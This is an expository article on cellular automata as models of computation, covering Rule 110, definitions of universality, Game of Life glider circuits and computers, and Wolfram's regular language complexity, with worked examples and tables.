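# Cellular automata and neural cellular automata as models of computation

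## Cellular automata and what it means for one to compute

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state together in discrete steps. Each cell is in one of a small set of states, and the same rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbors. Mitchell (1998), in *Computation in Cellular Automata*, credits the idea to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who suggested it to John von Neumann as a framework for studying how a machine could reproduce itself. Scientists have since used cellular automata to model fluid flow, earthquakes and the formation of biological patterns.

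Cellular automata are also a model of computation. Some rules short enough to fit on one line can carry out any calculation that a digital computer can, given the right starting pattern. In neural cellular automata, developed in 2020, a small neural network trained on data replaces the hand-written rule. Both kinds update each cell using only nearby cells, whereas the transformer, the network design behind large language models, lets every part of its input draw on every other part at once. Long addition and maze solving are good tasks for comparing the two approaches because an experimenter can check every answer and make the problem as large as desired.

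### Cells, neighbourhoods and steps

The grid may be a line, a plane or a lattice of higher dimension. A configuration is the state of every cell at one moment. A cell's neighbourhood is the set of cells whose states are used to update it, usually including the cell itself. The radius is how far the neighbourhood extends in each direction. On a line, radius r gives a neighbourhood of 2r + 1 cells. In two dimensions, *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) measures distance by the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, so radius 1 gives a 3 × 3 block, known as the Moore neighbourhood. The von Neumann neighbourhood leaves out the diagonal cells and is a cross of five cells.

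For a line of cells with radius 1, the whole definition fits in one equation:

s(i, t+1) = f( s(i−1, t), s(i, t), s(i+1, t) )

Here s(i, t) is the state of cell i at step t, and f is the rule, a finite table with one entry for each possible neighbourhood.

The update is synchronous, meaning that every cell computes its new state from the old configuration and all cells switch at once. This can affect what an automaton is able to compute. Baburin, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata*, studied automata on a line in which each cell depends only on itself and its left neighbour. With synchronous updates, some of these one-way automata can carry out any computation. If the cells update in an arbitrary order and the rule must work even under the worst order, none of them can do more than a machine with a fixed, finite memory.

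A grid in a real computer has edges, so programmers often join the two ends of a row into a ring. The grid also has finitely many configurations. Stephen Wolfram pointed out in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984) that N cells with k states each must enter a repeating cycle in fewer than kᴺ steps. For 20 two-state cells, that is fewer than 1,048,576 steps. Theorems about what a cellular automaton can compute therefore assume an infinite grid.

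### Rule numbers, and Rule 110 by hand

The elementary cellular automata have one dimension, two states (0 and 1) and radius 1. Three cells can take 2³ = 8 different patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. The following table defines Rule 110.

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
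| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom row, 01101110, which as a binary number is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110. Wolfram proposed this numbering in 1983. It works for all 256 tables, with the neighbourhoods listed from 111 down to 000 and the new states written underneath.

Hughes (2012), in *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2,5) Turing machine really universal?*, puts the same table into words. A 0 turns into a 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 turns into a 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. That makes the rule easy to run on paper. These are the first five steps from a single 1:

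```
step 0    0 0 0 0 0 1 0
step 1    0 0 0 0 1 1 0
step 2    0 0 0 1 1 1 0
step 3    0 0 1 1 0 1 0
step 4    0 1 1 1 1 1 0
step 5    1 1 0 0 0 1 0
```

At step 1, the cell to the left of the original 1 has the neighbourhood 001 and becomes 1. The original cell has 010 and stays 1, while the cell to its right has 100 and stays 0. Step 2 adds another 1 on the left, making the row 111. The middle cell now has the neighbourhood 111, so it becomes 0 at step 3 and the row is 1101. That 0 has the neighbourhood 101, so it becomes 1 at step 4. The row is then 11111, and at step 5 the three inner 1s become 0. These rows match *A070887*, the entry for Rule 110 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

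### The light cone

In one step, a cell's state can affect only cells at most r places away, where r is the radius. On a line, it can therefore affect at most 2rt + 1 cells after t steps. Likewise, at most 2rt + 1 cells can have influenced a given cell after t steps. These cells form its light cone, by analogy with physics, where nothing travels faster than light.

A signal therefore needs at least d/r steps to cross d cells. With radius 1, two cells 100 places apart cannot affect each other in fewer than 100 steps; with radius 3, the minimum is 34. Any rule of radius r needs at least (n − 1)/r steps to copy the first cell's initial state to the last cell in a row of n cells, so only a larger radius can lower this minimum for a given row.

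The bound is a maximum speed, and influence may spread much more slowly under a particular rule. In Rule 110, the left neighbour affects a cell's next state only when the cell and its right neighbour are both 1 (compare 011 with 111 in the table). Influence therefore passes easily to the left but only in this case to the right, which is why the pattern above grew in one direction.

### Simulating a Turing machine

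The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard measure of computing power. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands over one square and is in one of finitely many internal states. At each step the head reads the symbol under it and, following a fixed table, writes a symbol, changes its internal state, and moves one square left or right or stays put. The machine stops when it enters a halting state. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine as part of its input. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A cellular automaton is universal if it can simulate any Turing machine from a suitable starting configuration.

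The plainest way to get a universal automaton is to build the machine into the rule. Mitchell describes a two-dimensional design that Alvy Ray Smith published in 1971. One row of cells holds the symbols on the tape. In the row above, a single cell holds the head's internal state, and it sits directly over the symbol that the head is reading. At each step three things happen at once:

- the tape cell under the head takes on the symbol that the machine would write;
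- the cell that held the head goes blank;
- the cell to its left or right takes on the machine's new internal state, so the head has moved.

One step of the automaton matches one step of the machine. If the machine has m symbols and n internal states, each cell needs one more state than the larger of m and n. Marvin Minsky had found a universal Turing machine with six symbols and six states, so seven states per cell are enough.

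Nobody would dispute that Smith's automaton computes. With a rule that nobody designed for the purpose, such as Rule 110, the correspondence is far less direct, and it becomes necessary to settle what counts as a simulation. Cotler and colleagues require an encoder E, which turns a Turing machine's configuration c into a configuration of the automaton; a decoder D, which translates back; and a delay, the number of automaton steps that stand for one machine step. Write T for one step of the machine and G for one delay's worth of automaton steps. The automaton simulates the machine if

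D( Gᵗ( E(c) ) ) = Tᵗ(c)

for every c and every number of steps t. In words: encoding, running the automaton and decoding must give the same result as running the machine. (Their full definition also allows the pattern to drift sideways along the grid.)

Without further limits this condition is nearly worthless, as two of Cotler and colleagues' examples show. In one, the rule only shifts every state one cell to the left. The encoder writes the machine's successive configurations along the endless row, beginning with the starting one, and the decoder reads whichever has reached the origin. In the other, the automaton keeps the input unchanged and adds a 1 to a row of 1s at each step. The decoder counts the 1s and runs the Turing machine for that many steps itself. Both automata satisfy the equation for a universal machine, but neither computes anything of interest. The remedy is to require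 the encoder and decoder to finish within a computable time limit that depends on how much tape is in use, and to let the decoder inspect only a bounded region of the grid.

A Turing machine stops when it finishes, but a cellular automaton keeps updating forever, even if nothing changes any more, so it needs a separate convention for halting. In the definition Baburin and colleagues adopt, the programmer chooses in advance a finite pattern that must appear if the simulated computation finishes and must never appear if it does not. The decoder extracts the answer from the first configuration that contains the pattern. Detecting the pattern must be so easy that it involves no real computation.

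These conventions are still somewhat disputed. Ollinger (2009) wrote in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata* that Turing universality for cellular automata lacks a precise and general definition, and some early definitions did count shift automata as universal. This seems to matter little in practice, since Baburin and colleagues report that every universal construction they encountered in the literature satisfies the definition they use. Ollinger prefers a stricter property, intrinsic universality, which requires an automaton to simulate every other cellular automaton of its dimension, using a block of cells to represent each simulated cell. Intrinsic universality implies Turing universality, but the converse is false, and Ollinger listed whether Rule 110 is intrinsically universal as an open problem.

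### Universal and weakly universal

A Turing machine normally starts with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape. The corresponding start for a cellular automaton is a finite pattern on a background of 0s. Some universality proofs need more than this. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, call a machine weakly universal if it needs a fixed word repeated forever to the left of the input and another repeated forever to the right. The words do not depend on the input, so they cannot supply the answer, but they do make simulation easier. A simulator often marks up its stored program while reading it and has to undo the marks afterwards. With endless copies of the program, it can move on to a fresh one instead.

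The proof that Rule 110 is universal uses repeated words on both sides, so in this terminology it establishes weak universality. Hughes shows that this difference breaks an argument by Wolfram and Matthew Cook, who had claimed that a certain very small Turing machine is universal because it imitates Rule 110. The imitation they described started from a row with finitely many 1s, whereas their proof for Rule 110 relies on infinitely many. Cutting the repeated words off after n copies does not help, because finding a large enough n in general would require predicting how long an arbitrary computation will run, which Turing proved impossible. Trying one n after another does not help either, because some outside agent would have to keep restarting the machine. Hughes repaired the argument with a new construction that puts suitable repeating words on the Turing machine's own tape.

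Whether weak universality counts as universality depends partly on what counts as blank. A blank square on a tape is inert, but every cell in a cellular automaton applies the rule at every step, and Baburin and colleagues argue that no state is inherently blank. They add that modern definitions allow a repeating background because it carries only a finite amount of information. Still, anyone running such a computation must supply more and more of the background as it proceeds.

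### Wolfram's four classes

Proofs of universality are laborious, and Wolfram looked for a quicker guide in the patterns that rules produce from random starting rows. Class 1 rules lead to a uniform row, and class 2 rules to separate simple structures that stay fixed or repeat. Class 3 rules give chaotic patterns. Class 4 rules produce complex localised structures, some of them long-lived, and Wolfram conjectured that these rules can compute universally. Only two of the 32 two-state, radius-2 rules he pictured fell into class 4. Sorting rules by eye is not a reliable test of universality. The 1984 paper placed all the elementary rules in the first three classes, but a year later Wolfram conjectured that one of them, Rule 110, is universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

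### Ideas from machine learning

Writing rules by hand soon becomes impractical. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, note that two-state cells with a 3 × 3 neighbourhood already allow 2⁵¹² different rules. Neural cellular automata instead get their rules by training a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. It requires quantities that vary smoothly, which the entries in a table of 0s and 1s do not, so most neural cellular automata give each cell a list of real numbers as its state.

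A convolution applies one small filter at every position of a grid. On a row of 0s and 1s, a filter with the weights 4, 2 and 1 multiplies the left neighbour by 4, the cell by 2 and the right neighbour by 1, then adds the results to give a number from 0 to 7. Rule 110 then applies a second operation to each cell alone, which outputs 1 if the cell's number is 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise. A neural cellular automaton has the same two steps, but its filters are learned and a small learned network replaces the fixed rule in the second step.

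Global attention is the transformer's way of moving information. Each position compares itself with every other position, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain. The first and last items of a long input can thus interact within one layer, where a local rule would need many steps. The price is a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the input's length. (Language models usually restrict each position to itself and those before it.)

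Many different functions fit the same training examples, and a model's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby cells matter most and that the same operation works at every position. Attention builds in much weaker assumptions about distance, so a transformer has to learn from examples which positions are relevant.

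Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, such as adding 100-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most 20 digits. A local rule does not depend on the grid size, so it runs unchanged on a longer row. Because the light cone limits how far information travels in each step, a longer row often needs more steps, which gives a learned rule with small errors more chances to go wrong.

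## The Game of Life: circuits built from moving patterns

Von Neumann designed the first universal cellular automaton in 1952 to find out what logical organisation a machine needs to copy itself. Some answers are trivial, since under a suitable rule a single 1 will fill the grid with 1s. Mitchell recounts that von Neumann therefore required the machine to have the power of a universal Turing machine. He also wanted few states per cell, because a designer with unlimited states could pack most of the machine into each cell.

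Von Neumann's automaton has a two-dimensional grid, 29 states per cell and the five-cell von Neumann neighbourhood. Burks (1969) describes the states in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*. One is the blank state. Sixteen are wire states, which differ in direction (four options), kind (two options) and whether the cell carries a pulse. Four are junction states, and a junction sends out a pulse only when every wire leading into it delivers one. The remaining eight are intermediate states for a blank cell that is turning into a wire or a junction.

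The self-reproducing pattern contains a tape that lists the cells of the machine to be built. An arm grows into empty space and sets those cells one by one. If the tape describes the pattern itself, the arm builds a copy of the pattern, which then copies the tape and attaches it to the new machine. The tape serves first as instructions and then as data to copy. Mitchell notes that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, and that von Neumann came up with his design before biologists knew how DNA replicates.

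### The search for smaller rules

Von Neumann's rule has the parts of a computer almost built in, and other researchers tried to find out how far they could simplify it. Edgar Codd needed only eight states. Banks (1971) reduced the number to four for a machine that reproduces itself and two for one that only computes, in *Information Processing and Transmission in Cellular Automata*. For automata on a line, Smith found a universal rule with 18 states, and Lindgren and Nordahl found one with seven in *Universal Computation in Simple One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (1990).

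| Designer | Grid | States per cell | Cells in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | plane | 29 | 5 |
| Codd | plane | 8 | 5 |
| Codd | plane | 2 | 85 |
| Banks | plane | 3 | 5 |
| Banks | plane | 2 | 9 |
| Banks | plane | 2 | 5 |
| Smith | line | 18 | 3 |
| Lindgren and Nordahl | line | 7 | 3 |
| Lindgren and Nordahl | line | 4 | 5 |

Banks's rule uses two states and a five-cell neighbourhood. A 1 becomes 0 if exactly two of its four neighbours are 1 and they lie on adjacent sides, so corners wear away. A 0 becomes 1 if three or four of its neighbours are 1, so gaps fill in. All other cells stay the same. A wire is a band of 1s three cells thick, and the signal is a small gap that travels along one edge.

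This rule needs an endless repeating pattern as its starting background. This is because a cell just outside the smallest rectangle containing all the 1s of a finite pattern touches only one cell inside it. The pattern can therefore outgrow the rectangle only if a 0 with a single 1 beside it becomes a 1, and under such a rule it could never stop growing. Banks avoided this problem in one automaton by adding a third state and in another by adding the diagonal neighbours, which let an outside cell touch three inside cells. Both automata can start from a finite pattern and build more memory as the computation requires.

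In one dimension, a better encoding reduced the number of states from 18 to seven. According to Wolfram Science's *History of universality in 1D cellular automata*, Smith's rule and the seven-state rule both simulate the same machine, a universal Turing machine by Minsky with seven internal states and four symbols. Lindgren and Nordahl's general recipe uses m + n + 2 states for a machine with m symbols and n internal states, which would give 13 here. Margenstern (2013), in *About Strongly Universal Cellular Automata*, explains how they needed only seven. A moving pair of cells represents the head. One cell is a fixed marker, and the other encodes the machine's internal state and direction. Five symbols are enough for the second cell, and four of them can also serve as the tape symbols. The marker and a blank bring the total to seven.

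The seven-state rule is only weakly universal, because the blank squares of the simulated tape appear as a symbol repeated forever in both directions. Margenstern added four states to get an automaton that starts from a finite pattern and stops changing when the computation ends. Rule 110, which Cook had proved weakly universal years earlier, has only two states. His proof simulates a cyclic tag system, a simple machine that edits a string of bits without a moving head.

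### Life and its gliders

Conway's Game of Life, which became public in *Scientific American* in 1970, has two states, live and dead, and the nine-cell Moore neighbourhood. Its rule takes two sentences:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Nothing in Life's rule resembles a wire or a junction. Still, according to the *Universal computer* entry on LifeWiki, an encyclopedia that Life enthusiasts maintain, Conway hoped from the start to prove a simple rule universal.

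The most useful small pattern in Life is the glider, which has five live cells. Here are four steps of its motion, with # for a live cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
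```

After four steps, a glider returns to its original shape, one cell further down and one cell to the right, so it moves at a quarter of Life's maximum speed of one cell per step.

Conway asked whether a finite pattern could keep gaining live cells forever. William Gosper of MIT answered in 1970 with the glider gun, which stays in one place and sends out a new glider every 30 steps. Inside it, two small patterns shuttle back and forth, and when they meet they leave debris that turns into a glider.

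### Gates from collisions

Gliders from a gun pass any point on their path at regular intervals. A glider that arrives on schedule counts as a 1, and a missing glider counts as a 0. All the logic comes from one kind of collision, in which two gliders meet at right angles with the right timing and both vanish.

To make a NOT gate, send the input stream across the path of an unbroken stream from a gun. Every glider in the input destroys one of the gun's gliders. Where the input has a gap, the gun's glider gets through. For the input 10110 the result is:

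```
input A                            1 0 1 1 0
gun's stream before the crossing   1 1 1 1 1
gun's stream after the crossing    0 1 0 0 1
```

An AND gate has two crossings. The gun's stream first crosses input B and comes out carrying NOT B. It then crosses input A, which arrives slightly later so that matching bits meet. A glider in A survives only if it meets a gap in the gun's stream, and the stream has a gap exactly where B had a 1.

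```
input B                            1 1 0 1 0
gun's stream after crossing B      0 0 1 0 1
input A                            1 0 1 1 0
A after crossing the gun's stream  1 0 0 1 0
```

The last row has a 1 only in the first and fourth places, where A and B are both 1. One of the gun's gliders, in the fifth place, also survives both crossings. It is removed by an eater, a stationary pattern that destroys gliders without lasting damage to itself. Gliders like this one remain only where A and B are both 0, so sending them through a NOT gate instead of into an eater gives A OR B.

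*X-Rule's Precursor is also Logically Universal* (2016) gives Conway's full list of requirements for a computer, which includes memory, wires and a clock as well as gates. An empty path serves as a wire in Life, but gliders also have to turn corners, split into copies and arrive on time. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes patterns for each of these jobs. One reflects a glider back the way it came, and moving that reflector one cell further away delays the glider by eight steps, four out and four back.

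### Memory

The simplest memory is a loop of circulating gliders. In Rendell's version, a glider takes 240 steps to go round, and the loop has room for one glider every 30 steps, so it holds eight bits. A copying pattern in the loop sends one stream round again and a duplicate towards the exit. A stream from another gun normally destroys the duplicate, but a control signal can open a gap eight gliders long in that stream to let the stored bits out.

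A loop has a fixed capacity, but a universal computer needs unlimited memory. Conway solved this by storing a number as the distance between a stationary block of live cells and a reference point, and firing groups of gliders to push the block out or pull it in. Minsky had proved that a machine with only two such number registers can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The machine needs only two operations: add one to a register, or subtract one and jump to another instruction if the result is zero. A finite starting pattern is therefore enough, since the block can move as far into empty space as the computation requires. However, this method can take an enormous amount of space, because a string of 100 bits, read as a number, could put the block about 10³⁰ cells away.

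Berlekamp, Conway and Guy published this argument in *Winning Ways* in 1982, and most people took the matter as settled. Wolfram had no doubt that Life is universal, but he wrote in *Some Historical Notes* (2002) that nobody had given a complete and rigorous proof and that people often treated the existence of logic gates as sufficient. The Turing machines that enthusiasts had built in Life by then all had fixed-length tapes. His complaint was fair, but explicit constructions have since largely met it. In November 2002 Paul Chapman extended a working register machine with sliding blocks into a universal one that starts from a finite pattern. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) added formal proofs that particular Life circuits work correctly, including a circuit that simulates Life itself.

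Because Life is universal, no general procedure can determine whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out, as Mitchell points out.

### Computers that people have built

In 2000, Rendell completed a Turing machine in Life. It has three internal states and three symbols, and nine memory loops hold its table, one for each combination of state and symbol. Two stacks hold the tape, one for the squares to the left of the head and one for those to the right. When the head moves, one stack releases its nearest symbol and the other adds one.

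Each cell of a stack traps gliders between two walls, which are themselves streams of gliders. A trapped glider's round trip must take a multiple of both 30 steps, the interval between gliders in the walls, and four steps, the length of its own cycle. The shortest such trip is 60 steps, but a glider travels only 15 grid cells in that time, so the walls would have to be seven and a half cells apart, which the grid does not allow. Rendell therefore had to use 120 steps and a gap of 15 cells.

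In 2010 he replaced the three-state machine with a universal one that has 13 internal states and eight symbols. Its tape is longer but still has to be in place at the start, so, like the 2000 version, it needs an unbounded starting pattern to run computations of unlimited length.

The 2011 version removed that requirement. Two convoys of moving patterns travel outwards at half the maximum speed and fire gliders back at the ends of the stacks, where the collisions build new stack cells. They first lay down a field of stationary objects, then set some in motion and finally clear away what is left over. In his thesis, *Turing machine universality of the game of life*, Rendell compares the process to formatting blank storage media. The starting pattern has 692,013 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Fully universal Turing machine*, and fits in a box about 81,000 cells on a side.

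Nicolas Loizeau's 8-bit computer of 2016 is much closer to an ordinary processor. *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* describes an arithmetic unit, eight bytes of memory and a program of up to 32 lines, all made from four parts: a gun, a reflector, a glider duplicator and an eater. The guns fire every 60 steps instead of every 30, which leaves room for glider streams to cross without colliding. With the computer's 13 instructions, a 17-line program can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each instruction takes about two million steps of Life.

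In December 2024, a member of the ConwayLife forums who goes by "blah" released the 323, a 32-bit processor with 15 registers and separate working memory. Its design suits HashLife, a simulation algorithm that saves time by storing how blocks of cells develop and reusing the result whenever the same block reappears.

Either processor can start as a finite pattern and run a program that fits in its memory. But Loizeau's computer has only eight bytes for data, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine. According to LifeWiki, a finite pattern must either start with enough memory for its task or be able to build more, as Rendell's 2011 machine does.

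### A small rule and a large starting pattern

*Winning Ways* describes building a computer in Life as "just an engineering problem" once there are gates and wires, a remark quoted in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022). All of that engineering goes into the starting configuration. Life's two-sentence rule is the same for a single glider as for Loizeau's computer, which has 1,571,767 live cells according to LifeWiki's *8-bit programmable computer*. Loizeau changes the program by rearranging cells in one part of the pattern.

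A designer can shift some of this work back into the rule. WireWorld, which Brian Silverman devised in 1987, has four states and a rule that provides wires and moving signals, so its logic gates can be very small. In Life, nearly all of the work goes into the starting pattern. Since November 2022, enthusiasts have been able to use 15 gliders on an otherwise empty grid to produce any pattern that gliders can build, as *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains. The rule and the number of gliders are the same every time, so the starting arrangement of the gliders has to contain the whole design of the finished pattern.

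## Wolfram's computation theory: the sets of patterns a rule can produce

In *Computation Theory of Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1984) considered every possible starting row of cells, whereas each computer in Life runs from one carefully arranged starting configuration. Most rules turn some different rows into the same row, so after t steps some rows may be unreachable from any starting row. Wolfram asked which rows remain possible and how complicated a description of them has to be.

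Wolfram studied self-organisation, in which order emerges from a random start. The number of surviving rows is one measure of that order, but it doesn't show how intricate the order is. To describe that, he used formal language theory, a branch of computer science that classifies sets of strings by the memory a machine needs to recognise them.

### Languages and finite automata

A language here is any set of strings. The simplest machine for recognising a language is a finite automaton, which reads a string once from left to right and has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A language is regular if some finite automaton can recognise it. The strings without two 1s in a row form a regular language, because the machine only has to store whether the last symbol was a 1. The strings made of some 0s, a single 1 and then equally many 0s do not form a regular language, because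 the machine would have to store the number of 0s, which can exceed any fixed number of states.

Recognising the strings with matching 0s requires a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. Languages that require no more than this are context-free. Context-sensitive languages may require memory proportional to the length of the string, and unrestricted languages may require the endless tape of a Turing machine.

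A set of rows can be described by the finite blocks of cells that occur in them, even though an endless row is not itself a string. These blocks fully determine the set of rows that can appear after t steps, because a row can appear then exactly when every finite block in it can.

### Rule 76 in full

Wolfram's worked example is Rule 76, which changes a 1 to 0 if both its neighbours are 1 and leaves every other cell unchanged.

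| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each new cell depends on three old cells and shares two of them with the new cell to its right. Wolfram drew a graph with one node for each possible pair of values of the shared cells: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every neighbourhood abc gives an arrow from node ab to node bc, labelled with the new state that the rule assigns to abc.

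| From node | If the next old cell is 0 | If the next old cell is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | go to 00, label 0 | go to 01, label 0 |
| 01 | go to 10, label 1 | go to 11, label 1 |
| 10 | go to 00, label 0 | go to 01, label 0 |
| 11 | go to 10, label 1 | go to 11, label 0 |

A path through the graph represents an old row, and the labels along it give the new row. For example, the old block 0110 corresponds to the path 01, 11, 10, whose labels give the new block 11. Only the labels differ from one elementary rule to another.

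The graph contains every possible new row, but it is awkward for checking a particular row, because two arrows with the same label can leave the same node. The standard remedy, the subset construction, tracks all the nodes that a path with the right labels could have reached. Before any symbol is read, it tracks all four nodes.

| Nodes possible so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
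| 00, 01, 10, 11 (start) | 00, 01, 11 | 10, 11 |
| 00, 01, 11 | 00, 01, 11 | 10, 11 |
| 10, 11 | 00, 01, 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 00, 01 | none |
| 00, 01 | 00, 01 | 10, 11 |

Each line of the table is a state of a new machine in which every state has at most one outgoing arrow for each symbol. Four nodes have 15 non-empty subsets, but only five of them arise. The string 111 leads from the start to {10, 11}, then to {10}, then to the empty set, so no old row can produce it.

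Five states are still more than necessary. From the start, from {00, 01, 11} and from {00, 01}, a 1 leads to {10, 11} and a 0 leads to one of the same three sets. They accept exactly the same continuations, so they can merge into a single state. The smallest machine therefore has three states:

| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: no 1s just read | A | B |
| B: one 1 just read | A | C |
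| C: two 1s just read | A | not allowed |

The rows that can appear after one step of rule 76 are exactly those without the block 111. The rule leaves these rows unchanged, so the set stays the same from the first step onwards, and a row that contains 111 can only be a starting row.

The machine can also be used to count the surviving blocks. A permitted block of four or more cells ends in 0, 01 or 011, and any shorter permitted block can come before that ending. From length 4 on, each count is therefore the sum of the counts for the three previous lengths. The counts run 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 and so on, reaching 504 of the 1,024 possible blocks at length 10. The ratio between successive counts approaches 1.839, the real solution of λ³ = λ² + λ + 1. Wolfram defined the entropy of the set as the base-2 logarithm of this growth rate, which is about 0.879. A long stretch of n cells could hold n bits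 of information at the start but only about 0.879n bits afterwards.

This entropy counts each possible block once, however rarely it occurs, and the machine likewise shows only which blocks are possible. Of the 16 old blocks of length four, five produce 00, five produce 01, five produce 10, and only 0110 produces 11. The probability of the pair 11 therefore falls from 1/4 in a random row to 1/16 after one step. Wolfram defined a second entropy that takes such probabilities into account.

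### Any rule, any finite number of steps

The same construction works for every one-dimensional rule. Running a rule of radius r for t steps has the same effect as one step of a rule with radius rt, because a cell's light cone contains 2rt + 1 starting cells. The nodes of the graph are then blocks of 2rt cells. With k states per cell, there are finitely many such blocks (k²ʳᵗ), so the subset construction again gives a finite automaton. The set of possible rows is therefore regular for every rule and every finite t. Hurd's *Nonrecursive Cellular Automata Invariant Sets* (1990) credits this theorem to Benjamin Weiss.

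A graph with M nodes has 2ᴹ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the machine can have at most that many states. For an elementary rule, the limit is 15 states after one step, 65,535 after two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ after three.

Some regular sets, unlike the one defined by "no 111", cannot be described by a finite list of forbidden blocks. Under Rule 18, a cell becomes 1 if it was 0 and exactly one of its neighbours was 1. After one step, this excludes 111, 1101011, 11001011, 11010011 and infinitely many other blocks, but a machine with five states can recognise them all.

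The argument depends on the cells forming a line, so that a machine can read them in order and store only the last few. In two dimensions, a condition on neighbouring cells can force each row to represent the next step of a Turing machine's run, as Lindgren, Moore and Nordahl explain in *Complexity of Two-Dimensional Patterns*. A single static pattern can then contain an entire computation. According to Wolfram Science's *Undecidability in cellular automata*, even questions about one step are often undecidable in two dimensions, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly for every rule.

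### How fast the machines grow

Wolfram used the number of states in the smallest machine as his measure of complexity, and named it regular language complexity. He calculated it for the 32 elementary rules that treat left and right alike and leave a row of 0s unchanged. Six of them show the range:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 76 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
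| 128 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 54 | 9 | 17 | 94 | 675 |
| 104 | 15 | 265 | 2,340 | 1,394 |
| 22 | 15 | 280 | 4,506 | over 20,000 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Every row has a predecessor under this rule, so every row remains possible after any number of steps, and a finite automaton needs only one state to describe the set of possible rows. The number of states does not reflect the chaotic patterns that Rule 90 produces from random rows.

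Rule 128 keeps a 1 only if both neighbours are also 1, so every run of 1s loses a cell at each end in each step. After t steps, any two runs have at least 2t + 1 zeros between them. The machine needs one state for when a new run may begin, one for being inside a run, and 2t to count the zeros after a run. That gives 2t + 2 states, which matches the table.

Rule 22 is almost as simple to state: a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of the three cells in its neighbourhood was 1, and 0 otherwise. But its machines grow very rapidly, and Wolfram found no simple structure in them. In his sample, such growth was typical of rules with chaotic behaviour.

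Wolfram also suggested that the complexity never decreases over time under any rule, which might be a first step towards a version of the second law of thermodynamics for irreversible systems. This is false, since Rule 104 falls from 2,340 states to 1,394 in his own table. A simpler counterexample is Rule 8, which has three states after one step and one state after two (Wolfram 1986, *Tables of Cellular Automaton Properties*). Rule 8 produces a 1 only from the neighbourhood 011, so no two 1s are adjacent after the first step, and the second step turns every remaining 1 into a 0.

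Rule 110 is missing from the 1984 table because it treats left and right differently. The 1986 tables list 5, 20, 160 and 1,035 states for it over the first four steps, and 5, 20, 208 and 1,356 for its mirror image, Rule 124. The two rules produce the same patterns in reverse, but their counts differ because the machine reads from left to right, and recognising a string can take more memory in one direction than the other. In *[Cellular automaton state] network properties*, Wolfram later gave 5, 20, 206 and 1,353 for Rule 110, which is close to the earlier figures for Rule 124.

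Other researchers have extended the tables. De Oliveira, Ruivo and colleagues (2016), in *Advances in the study of elementary cellular automata regular language complexity*, developed another way to generate the machines and a method for detecting patterns in their growth. Where a pattern like 2t + 2 holds, it can hint at what happens in the long run.

### Limit sets

The limit set of a rule contains the configurations that can still appear after arbitrarily many steps. For Rule 76, it is the set of rows without 111. For Rule 128, the gap between two runs of 1s would have to be longer than any finite length, so a row in the limit set has at most one run of 1s. A finite automaton can recognise this pattern of 0s, then 1s, then 0s with three states, fewer than it needs for the set of rows possible at any finite step after the start.

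A run of n 1s belongs to this limit set because, for any number of steps t, it could have begun as a run of n + 2t 1s. But Rule 128 turns almost every random row into all 0s, so a random start would practically never produce most of the rows in the limit set.

The entropy of a limit set can sometimes be bounded without describing the set fully. Suppose that every second cell in a row is 0. Two steps of Rule 18 then change the remaining cells exactly as one step of Rule 90 would if they were neighbours. Since every row has a predecessor under Rule 90, all rows of this kind belong to the limit set of Rule 18. Half of their cells are free to take either state, so the entropy of the limit set is at least 0.5. The set of rows that can occur after one step has an entropy of about 0.811, which is an upper bound because later steps can only shrink the set.

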